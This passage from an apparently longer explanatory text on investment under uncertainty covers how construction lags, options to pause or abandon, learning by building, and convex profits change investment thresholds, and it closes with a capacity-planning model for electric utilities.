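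A multiple near 1 doesn't make a long project attractive. In the table, the twelve-year project has to be worth more than three times its cost to pass even the NPV rule.

The threshold can rise or fall as the lag grows. With volatility of 40%, a cost of delay of 5% and an interest rate of 2%, Milne and Whalley find that it first falls and then rises. It falls at first because the growing value of the right to pause outweighs the lost return, and it rises once the lag is long enough for the lost return to dominate.

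Friedl (2002), in *Sequential Investment And Time To Build*, also finds that the standard NPV rule works well. This separate model has a lag between the decision to invest and completion, and it lets the investor suspend investment or operations. Friedl notes that the result contrasts with most of the real-options literature and uses the model to put a value on the length of permit procedures.

Majd and Pindyck's original conclusion is still cited despite the correction. Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, cite them for the finding that time to build can strengthen the incentive to wait and see, though they add that the matter is debated. Kauppinen, Salo and Siddiqui (2016), in *The Impact of Uncertain Revenues and Costs on Time-to-Build Projects*, extended the 1987 model to projects with uncertain operating costs. They require values and slopes to match at the threshold,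 as Majd and Pindyck did, but they don't list the condition that Milne and Whalley added. The claim that a lag makes caution more valuable is worth checking, since it may rest on the 1987 numbers.

### If pausing is costly

Majd and Pindyck make the strong assumption that pausing construction is free. They acknowledge that a real investor would have to protect the half-built project from rust and keep the workers and equipment needed to resume. They left these costs out for simplicity and thought the model could easily include them.

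The low multiples for long projects depend on the assumption that pausing is free. As pausing becomes more expensive, C shrinks and the threshold rises back towards its value for a project that can't be paused. The threshold would be between 13 and 18 million in the three-year example, and between about 22 and 45 million in the twelve-year example. A mistake about the cost of pausing therefore does the most damage for long projects, where free pausing makes the NPV rule look safest.

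Even a small cost of stopping can matter. In the one-year widget factory, the right to stop saved the firm $50 after a price fall and reduced the advantage of waiting from $88 to $66. If closing the site costs $20, the advantage of waiting rises to $75. If closing costs $50 or more, the firm will finish the factory even if the price falls, so the right to stop is worthless.

If stopping or restarting construction costs money, the single threshold also splits in two. An investor who has started building will continue even if the project's value falls somewhat below the level that justified starting, to avoid that cost, and an investor who has paused will wait for a clear recovery before resuming. Work therefore stops less often than in Majd and Pindyck's model, and the pauses last longer.

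Kauppinen and colleagues recommend the pausing model mainly for projects with several stages, where work can halt between stages. They consider the model less appropriate the harder the work is to interrupt. For projects that are hard to interrupt, they recommend a model by Bar-Ilan and Strange in which the investor faces a fixed lag and can abandon the project.

In *A model of sequential investment* (1998), Bar-Ilan and Strange also model a project with two stages, each of which takes time. They solve it for free suspension, costly suspension and no suspension. If suspension is possible, lags are long enough and the output price is uncertain enough, the firm requires a lower price to begin the first stage than to begin the second. It may therefore complete the first stage and then wait, which they call exploratory investment. Completing the first stage shortens the time between good news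 and a finished project without committing the firm to the second.

### What faster building is worth

An investor can sometimes pay to shorten the lag. Majd and Pindyck estimated the most this would be worth for the 6 million project, using two construction methods with the same total cost. One allows spending of up to 0.5 million a year and takes at least twelve years, while the other allows up to 1 million a year and takes at least six.

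The faster method adds 0.98 million to the value of the opportunity if the finished project is currently worth 10 million, and about 2.8 million if it is worth 15 million. The gain grows with the project's value because the investor loses a share of that value for every year of construction.

Each year cut from construction adds more value when construction is already shorter. At a project value of 10 million, cutting construction from twelve years to six adds about 0.16 million per year saved. Instant building would make the opportunity worth 4 million, so going from six years to none would add about 0.42 million per year. One reason is that the slow project is still well below its threshold, so the investor may not start it for many years, if ever, and the present value of finishing it sooner is small.

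These estimates use the uncorrected method. The exact solution for a project that cannot be stopped gives gains of 0.97 and 2.83 million, almost the same as Majd and Pindyck's figures. In effect, they valued faster building for an investor who never pauses. Faster building is probably worth somewhat less to an investor who can pause, because the right to pause adds more value to a twelve-year project than to a six-year one.

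Faster construction usually costs more as well. Fernandes and Rigato give the example of the Pentagon, which crews built around the clock during the Second World War to meet an accelerated schedule. The budget was $35 million and the final cost was $63 million. They also use data on large projects in India to show that firms partly choose how long construction takes. When some banks had to cut lending after audits that began in 2015, firms that relied more on those banks started fewer projects but finished the ones under way sooner. When credit is more expensive, firms place more value on getting revenue early, and a nearly complete project is the quickest source of it.

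Majd and Pindyck treat the maximum rate of spending as a technical limit. If firms can pay extra to exceed it, an investor should use the formulas with the lag that remains after any speeding up that is worth the expense.

### When building is how the investor learns

In all these models, an investor who waits learns as much as one who starts. In many projects, though, the only way to find out how hard the work is, or how useful the result will be, is to do some of it.

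Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, analysed the extreme case, in which information comes only from spending. The investor pays for a project in many stages, revises the estimate of its benefit after each one, and can abandon it at any point. The benefit comes only at the end. They assume that the estimate follows a normal distribution and that its standard deviation falls in proportion to the expected remaining cost.

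Let C now stand for that expected cost, μ for the expected benefit and s for its standard deviation. The investor should continue as long as

$$C \le s\,\frac{\phi(\mu/s)}{1-\Phi(\mu/s)}$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. If s is close to zero, the rule is to continue when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, as under the NPV rule. Uncertainty then makes the rule more lenient. For an expected cost of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, the project deserves funding if the expected benefit is at least 79. With a standard deviation of 100, an expected benefit of 30 is enough.

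Once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.25 times the cost, the investor should continue even if the expected benefit is slightly negative, because continuing doesn't commit them to finishing. They will stop most such projects early, at little cost, and complete only those whose prospects improve a great deal.

Roberts and Weitzman use the example of oil exploration. A seismic test only provides information, but it costs much less than a rig and reveals a lot about whether the rig would be profitable. A company may therefore be right to test a field even if it expects to lose money on it. If the company can choose the order of the stages, it should begin with those that remove the most uncertainty per dollar.

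Waiting has no value in this model, since an investor who isn't spending learns nothing. But the model leaves out interest and news from outside the project, which make waiting attractive in other models. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, included both learning by building and learning from outside news. The investor knows what the finished project will be worth but not what it will cost. Technical uncertainty concerns how much time, effort and material the job will take, and only building resolves it. Input-cost uncertainty concerns wages, prices and regulations, which change whether or not the firm builds.

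Two small examples show how these have opposite effects. In the first, a project pays $2.80 when complete. The first phase costs $1 and has a 50% chance of completing it. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing $4. If the firm had to finish the project, the expected cost would be $3 and the NPV would be −$0.20. But the firm can stop if the first phase proves insufficient, which raises the NPV to 0.5 × $2.80 − $1 = $0.40. It should start, and it would gain nothing by waiting.

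In the second example the project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today. Next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal odds, and there is no interest. Building now has an NPV of $0.20. Waiting, and building only if the cost falls, is worth $0.60.

With technical uncertainty alone and no interest, Pindyck's model has an exact solution. Let v be the standard deviation of the total cost as a share of expected cost. The firm should start if the expected cost is below

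$$K^* = V\left(1 + \frac{v^2}{1+v^2}\right)$$

If technical uncertainty gives a project's cost a standard deviation of 25%, the project is worth starting even when its expected cost exceeds its value by up to 6%. A standard deviation of 50% raises that margin to 20%. These effects are moderate, and outside uncertainty, such as fluctuating input costs, usually has a stronger one. For a project worth 10, with an interest rate of 5% and spending of at most 2 a year, the highest acceptable cost is 8.9 without uncertainty. Technical uncertainty of about 47% raises it to 10.7, input costs that fluctuate by 20% a year lower it to 4.9, and both together lower it to 5.9.

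Pindyck applied the model to American nuclear power plants at the end of 1982, a few years after the Three Mile Island accident. Construction costs were rising steeply, and utilities had to decide whether to keep building. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000. Its expected cost averaged $1,435, and construction was likely to take around ten years. He estimated technical uncertainty from the differences in expected cost between plants, and input-cost uncertainty from how the average changed from year to year.

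The table gives the highest expected cost per kilowatt at which a utility should have built:

| Technical uncertainty (standard deviation of total cost) | Stable input costs | Input costs fluctuating 7% a year | Input costs fluctuating 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,550 | $1,251 | $867 |
| 17% | $1,609 | $1,260 | $871 |
| 46% | $1,881 | $1,293 | $887 |

If input costs were stable, the average plant was worth building, and technical uncertainty strengthened the case for building it by 4% to 21%. If those costs fluctuated by only 7% a year, the average plant was no longer worth building, and the utility should have waited to see what happened to costs. If they fluctuated by 20% a year, the utility should have stopped work even on plants that were 40% complete. Several utilities canceled plants in those years, including one that was more than 90% complete.

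The 7% and 20% figures are the ends of a wide range, because Pindyck had only six years of data on average costs. He also assumed that a utility could stop construction at no cost and resume later. If stopping was expensive, the case for halting a plant already under construction was weaker than it appears in the table.

Most of the outside uncertainty came from regulators, who kept changing the requirements in ways utilities couldn't predict. Waiting was valuable because a utility could see the new rules before sinking money into a plant built to the old ones, though it could not learn by waiting how difficult its own plant would be to build. Pindyck expects uncertainty about a project's difficulty to matter more in some research and development projects, where greater uncertainty of this kind would be a reason to begin.

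## When the project can be abandoned

An investor who abandons a project gives up the right to resume it, which a pause would preserve. Yet the option to abandon is why Bar-Ilan and Strange found, surprisingly, that more uncertainty can make it best to start sooner (*Investment Lags*, *American Economic Review*, 1996).

### The bad news principle

In 1983 Ben Bernanke argued that a firm's willingness to invest now depends on its current return and on how bad the possible bad news is, but not on how good the possible good news is. He called this the bad news principle.

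Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, proves it for a firm whose profit moves up or down by one step each period. The firm can enter the market now or wait until profit next rises. Once profit has risen, it is in the market either way and earns the same from then on, so those later profits cancel out of the comparison. The firm should enter now if

$$E > (1 - B)\,I$$

where E is the present value of the profits it would earn before the rise, I is the entry cost and B is the expected discount factor for the date of the rise. The left side is what the firm loses by waiting, and the right side is what it saves by paying later or never. Nothing in the condition depends on how high profit goes after the rise.

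The widget factory shows the same thing. With instant building, waiting was worth $86 more than building now. If a government caps the price at $120, the NPV of building now falls from $300 to $150, but the value of waiting also falls by $150, so waiting is still worth $86 more. Maoz concludes more generally that a tax or regulation that affects only very high profits makes a project less valuable without changing the profit at which a firm should enter.

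Uncertainty discourages investment in this setting because a wider spread of outcomes makes the bad ones worse. It also makes the good ones better, but a firm that waits can still take full advantage of them.

### What changes when building takes a year

If construction takes time, a firm that waits for good news before building loses sales after the news arrives, whereas a firm that can build instantly does not. The widget factory in the earlier example takes a year to build, with $200 due at the start and $600 on completion. A firm that waits, sees the price rise to $150 and then starts building will miss a year of sales at $150. Because the price rise has even odds and is a year away, that loss is worth $68 today. The good price therefore no longer cancels out of the comparison between starting now and waiting, and each extra dollar on it adds about 45 cents to the advantage of starting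 now.

This isn't enough to reverse the effect of uncertainty. If the firm has to finish what it starts, each dollar off the bad price reduces the advantage of starting now over waiting by $5, because the owner will sell at that price every year. A dollar off the bad price matters eleven times as much as a dollar added to the good price, so a wider spread between them still favours waiting.

The option to abandon limits the firm's loss when the price falls. Below about $55, the finished factory is worth less than the $600 still due, so the firm abandons the project and loses only the $200 it has already spent, whether the price falls to $50 or to zero. Once the low price is below $55, a wider spread increases the gain from a high price without increasing this loss, and the advantage of waiting starts to shrink.

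The table shows how much more waiting is worth than starting now, as next year's two possible prices move apart around an average of $100:

| Next year's price | Instant building | One-year lag, must finish | One-year lag, may abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 or $60 | $36 | $43 | $43 |
| $150 or $50 | $86 | $88 | $66 |
| $160 or $40 | $136 | $134 | $61 |
| $180 or $20 | $236 | $225 | $52 |
| $200 or $0 | $336 | $316 | $43 |

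The lag makes very little difference if the firm must finish. If it can abandon the factory, the advantage of waiting peaks when the bad price is about $55 and then declines. The advantage is positive in every row, so this firm should wait in each case. For a project closer to the margin, greater uncertainty could make starting better than waiting.

Abandonment has no such effect when building is instant, because the firm has spent the full $800 before the news arrives and has no running costs to save by closing.

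When a project has a lag and can be abandoned, a price cap also affects timing. Capping the good price at $120 raises the advantage of waiting from $66 to $79. A windfall tax can therefore delay a project that is slow to build, even if it wouldn't affect the timing of a quick one.

### Entering slowly and leaving quickly

Bar-Ilan and Strange started from a 1989 model by Avinash Dixit, in which a firm pays an entry cost to begin production, earns the price less a running cost, and can pay an exit cost to stop. The price changes continuously, following a geometric Brownian motion. Dixit's firm enters at a high price and leaves at a low one, and greater uncertainty moves the two thresholds further apart. Bar-Ilan and Strange added a fixed lag between the decision to enter and the first revenue. Zhang (2015) points out in *Entry-exit decisions with implementation delay under uncertainty* that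 they reduced the problem to a system of equations but didn't prove that the system has exactly one solution.

A simple example with the same ingredients shows the size of the effect. Suppose the running cost is 1 a year, the interest rate is 2.5% and the price has no trend. Entry costs 1, due when the project is complete even if the firm has decided not to operate it. Leaving is free and immediate, but permanent. With no uncertainty, the firm would enter at any price above 1.025, which covers the running cost and the interest on the entry cost. These are the entry thresholds under uncertainty:

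| Volatility of the price | No exit, any lag | Free exit, no lag | Free exit, six-year entry lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.60 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| 20% | 2.44 | 1.74 | 1.56 |
| 30% | 3.60 | 2.16 | 1.81 |
| 40% | 5.13 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

Most of the reduction comes from the right to abandon the project, which matters even without a lag because the firm can stop paying running costs. The lag lowers the entry threshold further, and by more when the price is more volatile. When volatility rises from 10% to 40%, the threshold rises by 91% without a lag and by 55% with one. Uncertainty still delays entry throughout the table, but much less than in the standard model.

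*Urban development with lags* (1996), a companion paper about land, also finds that uncertainty deters development less when building takes time, though in some cases developers still build later than they would under certainty. The lag can also lead developers to build on distant land before land nearer the city, a pattern known as leapfrog development.

The speed of exit matters as much as the speed of entry. Zhang solves a model in which the same lag applies to both, so a firm that decides to close must keep operating, perhaps at a loss, until the lag has passed. A lag of length h multiplies the entry and exit thresholds by the same factor, e^(−μh), where μ is the growth rate of the price. In the example above, μ is zero and the factor is 1, so if exit also took six years, the entry thresholds would return to their no-lag values, which range from 1.36 to 2.60. With a growing price, the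 thresholds would be lower, but volatility would still raise them by the same percentages as without a lag.

Uncertainty deters investment less when entry is slow and exit is quick. If exit is also slow, because of long contracts or obligations to staff, for example, we shouldn't expect the lag to have this effect.

The effect of uncertainty about completion also depends on what happens to a firm that hasn't yet invested. In *Investment and Abandonment Under Economic and Implementation Uncertainty*, Tsekrekos (2002) makes the building time random and allows the firm to abandon the project before or after completion. He assumes that a firm still waiting when the completion event occurs loses the opportunity, much as a laboratory might lose a patent race. Uncertainty about completion can then make the firm invest earlier or later, depending on how it affects the value of the finished project.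 Helen Weeds had studied a similar case in her doctoral thesis, but assumed that the event doesn't affect a firm that hasn't invested. In her model, uncertainty about completion always raises the investment threshold above its level under certainty. Tsekrekos attributes the difference to this assumption, and thinks that which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the project.

### When most of the money is due at the end

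In the entry-exit example, the firm abandons the project to avoid running costs. A firm may also abandon a project during construction to avoid the remaining payments. In *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay*, Gauthier and Morellec point out that the lag creates this option and calculate its value for investors who have more or less freedom to use it.

The 6 million project shows when this option is strong enough to reverse the effect of uncertainty. Suppose the investor pays S = 0.6 million at the start, for design and permits, and the other X = 5.4 million on completion in six years. When the second payment falls due, the investor can refuse it and walk away with nothing. Starting the project is then the same as paying S for a financial call option, the right to buy an asset at a fixed price on a fixed date. The standard Black-Scholes formula gives the value of having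 started:

$$F(V) = Ve^{-\delta h}N(d_1) - Xe^{-rh}N(d_2) - S$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(V/X) + (r-\delta+\sigma^2/2)h}{\sigma\sqrt{h}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{h}$$

N is the cumulative normal distribution, and N(d₂) is the risk-adjusted probability that the investor will complete the project. The right to start is still worth AV^β, and requiring values and slopes to match at the threshold gives

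$$V^*e^{-\delta h}N(d_1) = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\left(S + Xe^{-rh}N(d_2)\right)$$

If completion were certain, both values of N would be 1 and this would be the formula for a project that cannot be stopped. Otherwise V\* appears on both sides, inside d₁ and d₂, so the investor has to find it by trial and error. At an interest rate of 2%, the thresholds in millions are:

| Volatility | δ = 6%, six years, must finish | δ = 6%, six years, may abandon | δ = 12%, six years, must finish | δ = 12%, six years, may abandon | δ = 12%, ten years, may abandon |
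|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 7.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| 10% | 8.6 | 8.2 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 15.7 |
| 20% | 11.1 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 10.5 | 14.3 |
| 30% | 14.7 | 11.6 | 15.8 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| 40% | 19.6 | 14.1 | 19.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |

With a cost of delay of 6%, uncertainty always raises the threshold, though by less if the investor can abandon the project. With a cost of delay of 12% and a six-year lag, the threshold hardly responds to uncertainty, dipping by about 5% as volatility rises to 20% and then climbing back. With a ten-year lag, it falls by almost a fifth.

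The cost of delay matters because it measures what the investor loses by being late to a project that turns out well. If that loss is small, the investor can wait for good news before building. The lag matters because the project's value can change a lot in ten years, which makes the right to refuse the final payment more valuable.

The reversal is modest, but the option to abandon the project greatly reduces how far uncertainty raises the threshold. At 40% volatility and a cost of delay of 12%, an investor who must finish the six-year project should hold out for 19.2 million, against 11.4 million for one who can abandon it.

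These results depend heavily on the investor paying late. If the investor has to pay 3 million at the start and 3 million on completion, raising volatility from 10% to 40% increases the threshold for the six-year project from 12.2 to 18.9 million, even with a cost of delay of 12% and the option to abandon. By the time the second payment is due, the finished project is usually worth more than 3 million, so the investor rarely abandons it.

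Being able to recover money already spent has the same effect as paying late. Suppose the investor pays the full present value of 5.39 million at the start, but can sell the finished project for 5.4 million if it turns out to be worth less. This position has the same value as paying 0.6 million now with the right to refuse the rest, so the thresholds are identical. This helps explain why Sarkar and Zhang find that greater uncertainty need not raise the threshold when a project is reversible enough. An investor who could sell the project for only 3 million would be in the same position as the investor who paid half at the start, and uncertainty would again strongly deter investment.

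Real projects meet the late-payment condition mainly in their early stages. American commercial developers often abandon projects during planning but almost never during construction, so it seems they can in practice walk away until they sign the main contracts. In the six-year example, with 20% volatility and a 12% cost of delay, the investor has a 54% risk-adjusted probability of abandoning the project. An organisation that finds it embarrassing or politically impossible to cancel half the projects it starts doesn't really have this option, so the figures for projects that must be finished apply to it instead.

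### A lower threshold can hide a high value of waiting

At 20% volatility, the investor with the 12% cost of delay should start the six-year project at 10.5 million. If NPV is calculated on the assumption that the investor will finish, the NPV rule gives a threshold of 11.1 million. The hurdle multiple is then 0.95, and the investor should start even though the NPV calculated this way is −0.26 million, so the usual advice to set a higher threshold than the NPV rule does is wrong here.

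But that NPV leaves out the right to abandon, which is worth 0.80 million at the threshold. Including it raises the NPV of starting to 0.54 million. An investor who counted the right to abandon but ignored the value of waiting would start much too early, at 8.6 million. The hurdle multiple relative to that figure is 1.23, slightly higher than the 1.19 for a project that must be finished.

The gap is wider at 40% volatility, where the investor who includes the right to abandon but ignores waiting would start at 5.7 million, half the optimal threshold of 11.4 million. Uncertainty makes both a started project and waiting more valuable, and these two large effects offset each other, so the threshold stays nearly flat. An investor who included only one of them would start far too early or far too late.

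### When profits gain more from good prices than they lose from bad ones

Without an option to abandon, the lag usually doesn't change how uncertainty affects investment. When the only choice is when to start, Milne and Whalley get the standard hurdle multiple, and Zhang gets the same multiple for a firm that would never find it worthwhile to leave. In the capacity model of *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (2014), more uncertainty always delays investment, and the size of that effect doesn't depend on the lag.

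Convex profits can change this even if the firm can never abandon the project. Profits are convex when a rise in price increases them by more than an equal fall reduces them, typically because the firm produces more when the price is high. If profit equals the square of the price, for example, a certain price of 100 gives a profit of 10,000, while equal odds of 150 and 50 give an average of 12,500. Uncertainty raises expected profit by a quarter, even though the expected price is still 100.

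Suppose the price has no trend, profit is proportional to its square, and a risk-neutral firm pays the cost K on completion. Expected profit then grows at σ² a year, even though the expected price doesn't grow at all. With a discount rate ρ, the firm should start when its potential profit, at today's price, reaches

$$\pi^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,(\rho-\sigma^2)\,e^{-\sigma^2 h}\,K$$

where β comes from the usual formula, but using the growth and volatility of profit instead of those of the price. The final exponential is the expected growth in profit during construction. It becomes more important as either the lag or the uncertainty increases.

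For a cost of 100 and a discount rate of 10%, these are the yearly profits at which the firm should start:

| Volatility of the price | No lag | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5% | 12.4 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 11.8 |
| 10% | 15.0 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| 15% | 17.9 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| 20% | 21.2 | 17.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| 25% | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.2 | 7.1 |

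With no lag or a five-year lag, the threshold rises with uncertainty across the full range of volatilities in the table. With a ten-year lag, the threshold peaks at a volatility between 15% and 20%, and with a twenty-year lag at around 10%. Beyond the peak, more uncertainty brings investment forward.

Maoz's exact version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model also produces an inverse U-shaped relationship between investment and uncertainty when the lag is long enough. In *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship*, a longer lag and more convex profits each widen the range in which uncertainty encourages investment.

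The working-paper version, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, says that the inverse U is in the profit level that triggers investment. As uncertainty increases, this threshold rises and then falls, so a little uncertainty discourages investment and a lot encourages it. An inverse U in investment itself would mean the opposite order. Both orders can occur in different models. In the six-year project with a 12% cost of delay, the threshold fell first and rose later, because the final payment was so large that the right to refuse it mattered even at low volatility. A long lag alone doesn't determine whether more uncertainty encourages or discourages investment, so anyone applying these results has to calculate the threshold for the project at hand.

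Convex profits, like the option to abandon, lower the threshold by making the project worth more. With a twenty-year lag, raising volatility from 10% to 20% lowers the profit at which the firm should start, from 12.3 to 9.5. The hurdle multiple nevertheless rises from 1.67 to 3.53, because the profit at which the NPV rule favours starting falls much faster, from 7.4 to 2.7. Following the NPV rule would therefore be a bigger mistake at the higher volatility.

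## Choosing when and how much to build when shortage is costly

In the models so far, an investor who starts too late loses some profit, but an electric utility that does so can't meet demand and has to buy expensive power from its neighbours. The utility also has to decide how large each new plant should be, a choice that doesn't arise for a single project of fixed size. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello analyse timing and size together in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, a working paper from 2000 that appeared in a journal in 2002.

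### A supplier that must meet demand

Demand for electricity grows by g megawatts a year on average and fluctuates around that trend. In this section σ is the standard deviation of a year's change in demand, in megawatts rather than per cent. The utility can't influence demand by changing its prices, so it can respond only by building.

Let y be excess capacity, meaning capacity minus demand, which is negative during a shortage. The yearly cost of a mismatch is

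$$f(y) = \begin{cases} q\,y & \text{if } y > 0 \\ -p\,y & \text{if } y \le 0 \end{cases}$$

where q is the cost of keeping a unit of capacity idle for a year and p is the shortage cost, the loss per unit of unmet demand per year. A new plant costs a fixed amount k plus c for each unit of capacity. The utility pays the whole cost at the start, construction takes h years and nobody can stop it, and the plant then lasts forever.

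Because of the fixed cost k, building a large plant occasionally is cheaper than adding a little capacity every month. The best plan has a trigger s and a target S. When excess capacity falls to s, the utility starts a plant of size S − s.

### Why only committed capacity matters

With a long lag, a utility may have several plants under construction at once, all at different stages. Its plan needs to account only for their total capacity, not each plant's size and completion date. A plant started today will open in h years, and by then every plant now under construction will also be open. Today's decision can't affect anything that happens before that date. The utility can therefore add the capacity it is building to the capacity it has built and compare the sum, which planners call committed capacity, with demand.

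The same logic applies to a shop that reorders goods. In *Inventory Models with Continuous, Stochastic Demands* (Browne and Zipkin, 1991), the stock on the shelf one delivery lag from now equals today's stock plus everything on order, minus what customers buy in the meantime. *Explicit Solution of Inventory Problems with Delivery Lags* proves that the best ordering policy depends only on the sum of stock on hand and stock on order.

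This simplification works only if the lag is fixed and the utility is certain to finish every plant it starts. If it can cancel plants, its capacity in h years could be anywhere between what it has already built and its committed capacity. If the lag is random, a plant started today may open before one started last year. *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* considers that case and finds no straightforward way to define committed capacity.

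### The electric utility

Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello chose figures typical of electricity generation. Capacity costs $1,000 per kilowatt, plus a fixed $100 million per plant, so a 1,000-megawatt plant costs $1.1 billion. Idle capacity costs $100 per kilowatt per year and a shortage costs $250, within the range of $200 to $300 that utilities paid in the 1980s to avoid peak demand. Demand grows by 350 megawatts a year and the discount rate is 5%.

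The table shows the best plan when demand is almost certain and when it is very uncertain. The trigger is committed capacity minus current demand.

| Building lag | σ (megawatts) | Trigger (megawatts) | Plant size (megawatts) | Years between plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | −70 | 920 | 2.6 |
| 1 year | 450 | −440 | 1,270 | 3.6 |
| 8 years | 10 | about 2,230 | about 1,090 | 3.1 |
| 8 years | 450 | about 2,255 | about 1,090 | 3.1 |

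With a one-year lag, greater uncertainty lowers the trigger by 370 megawatts. Demand takes about a year to grow by that much, so the next plant starts about a year later. That plant is also bigger, which partly makes up for the delay.

With an eight-year lag, the trigger is positive because demand will grow by about 2,800 megawatts before a new plant opens. The same increase in uncertainty now raises the trigger by less than a month's growth in demand. Construction starts a little earlier, and the plant's size hardly changes.

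Even with the eight-year lag, the utility plans to run short of capacity. If it starts building at the trigger, it expects a shortage of nearly 570 megawatts just before the new plant opens. Accepting a temporary shortage lets it postpone paying more than a billion dollars.

As with projects that can be abandoned, a long lag makes it costly to wait for news. If the utility waits, it risks a shortage that it can't fix for years. In this example, that risk nearly offsets the risk of building a plant that nobody needs.

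Uncertainty changes how much spare capacity the utility has on average, but not how much it builds in the long run, since long-run capacity has to follow demand. With the eight-year lag, average spare capacity goes from a shortage of 20 megawatts to a surplus of 292. Most of this increase would occur under any plan of this kind, because surplus capacity accumulates whenever demand falls and the utility can't remove it.

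A higher shortage cost makes the utility start sooner. Doubling it to $500 raises the eight-year trigger by about 300 megawatts, which brings the next plant forward by roughly ten months.

### When the best plan ignores uncertainty

If the utility doesn't discount the future, the solution becomes much simpler. In the simplest case, with steady demand growth and no lag, excess capacity falls from a high point S₀ to a low point s₀, jumps back to S₀ when a new plant opens, and then falls again.

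Suppose the utility puts off every opening by one day. Each cycle gains a day of shortage at its worst level, at a yearly rate of p|s₀|, and loses a day of idle capacity at its highest level, at a yearly rate of qS₀. In the best plan these must be equal, or the utility could save money by moving the openings. The average cost of mismatch is half of this common value. Larger plants raise it, but they spread the fixed cost over more years. Minimising the sum of the two gives

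$$s_0 = -\sqrt{\frac{2gkq}{p(p+q)}}, \qquad S_0 = \sqrt{\frac{2gkp}{q(p+q)}}$$

In the example, the utility lets a shortage reach 283 megawatts and then adds 990, which leaves 707 idle. The 283-megawatt shortage and the 707 megawatts of idle capacity each cost it about $71 million a year.

When demand grows steadily, a construction lag changes only the date the utility starts building. Demand will grow by gh during construction, so the utility adds gh to both numbers. With an eight-year lag, it starts a plant when committed capacity falls to 2,517 megawatts above demand, and the plant opens at the same time as it would without the lag.

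Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello find that fluctuating demand doesn't alter this plan either, provided that the lag is at least

$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2kq}{p\,g\,(p+q)}}$$

They call this certainty equivalence because the utility should choose the same trigger and plant size as it would if it knew future demand exactly, even though uncertainty raises its costs.

The critical lag h\* is |s₀|/g, the time demand takes to grow by the planned shortage. When the lag is longer than h\*, the utility has to start building while committed capacity still exceeds demand. The cost of a surplus is proportional to its size, so as long as there is a surplus, high and low surprises in demand average out and σ does not affect the decision.

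In the formula, k is $100 million, g is 350,000 kilowatts a year, and the shortage cost p and idle-capacity cost q are in dollars per kilowatt per year. With q at 100, a shortage cost of 250 gives a critical lag, h\*, of 0.81 years. Lowering the shortage cost to 100 raises the critical lag to 1.69 years, because the utility tolerates a larger shortage. Even with a shortage cost of 10, a tenth of q, the critical lag is 7.2 years, less than the eight years a power plant takes to build.

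The result is sensitive to the discount rate. At a rate of zero, a one-year lag is enough to make uncertainty irrelevant. At 5%, the utility with the one-year lag delays its next plant by a year.

### Surprises during construction

Certainty equivalence also depends on a shortcut in how the working paper calculates the cost of mismatch during the h years after a decision. The paper applies the cost function to expected excess capacity instead of averaging the cost over the possible outcomes. The two results differ because the cost function has a kink at zero.

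Suppose that when a plant opens, the utility is equally likely to have 1,000 megawatts too many or 1,000 too few. It pays $100 million a year in the first case and $250 million in the second, an average of $175 million. The shortcut gives a cost of zero because expected excess capacity is zero. Browne and Zipkin's formula for the average shortage therefore depends on the whole distribution of demand during the lag, not just its mean.

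The omission is large when the lag is long. With σ at 450, eight years of surprises have a standard deviation of 450 × √8, or about 1,270 megawatts, which is more than the capacity of a plant.

Without discounting, the surprises in demand are not hard to put back. In the long run, the committed surplus is distributed as the sum of two independent amounts. One is uniform between s and S, and the other is exponential with mean σ²/2g, which reflects the times when demand falls back. The surplus or shortage h years later is the committed surplus minus the growth in demand over those years, which includes a normally distributed surprise with standard deviation σ√h. The utility then picks the s and S with the lowest average cost.

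The table gives the results for an eight-year lag. The balance is the surplus or shortage the utility expects just before a plant opens if construction starts at the trigger.

| Shortage cost ($ per kilowatt per year) | Balance, demand certain | Balance, σ = 450 | Effect of uncertainty on the start | Plant size, certain | Plant size, σ = 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −592 | about −1,250 | 1.9 years later | 1,183 | about 1,940 |
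| 250 | −283 | about −340 | 2 months later | 990 | about 1,690 |
| 500 | −153 | about +260 | 1.2 years earlier | 917 | about 1,570 |

At the original shortage cost of $250, uncertainty still has little effect on timing. It delays the next plant by two months, compared with about nine if building were instant, so a long lag does make timing less sensitive to uncertainty in this case. But this is because $250 happens to be close to the point where the risks of shortage and idle capacity cancel out. Uncertainty is a strong reason to wait if a shortage costs no more than idle capacity, but a strong reason to start early if it costs five times as much, in which case the utility plans for a surplus as a safety margin.

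Plant size rises by about 70% at a shortage cost of $250. When the utility can't predict its needs to within 1,000 megawatts, it gains little by paying the fixed cost often to match the forecast closely.

Surprises during construction also change the value of a shorter lag. In the working paper's solution without discounting, average cost is the same for every lag above 0.81 years, so the utility would pay nothing to cut construction from eight years to one. When the calculation includes these surprises, that cut saves about $83 million a year when σ is 450. With the eight-year lag, uncertainty costs the utility about $115 million a year, compared with the working paper's figure of nearly $30 million.

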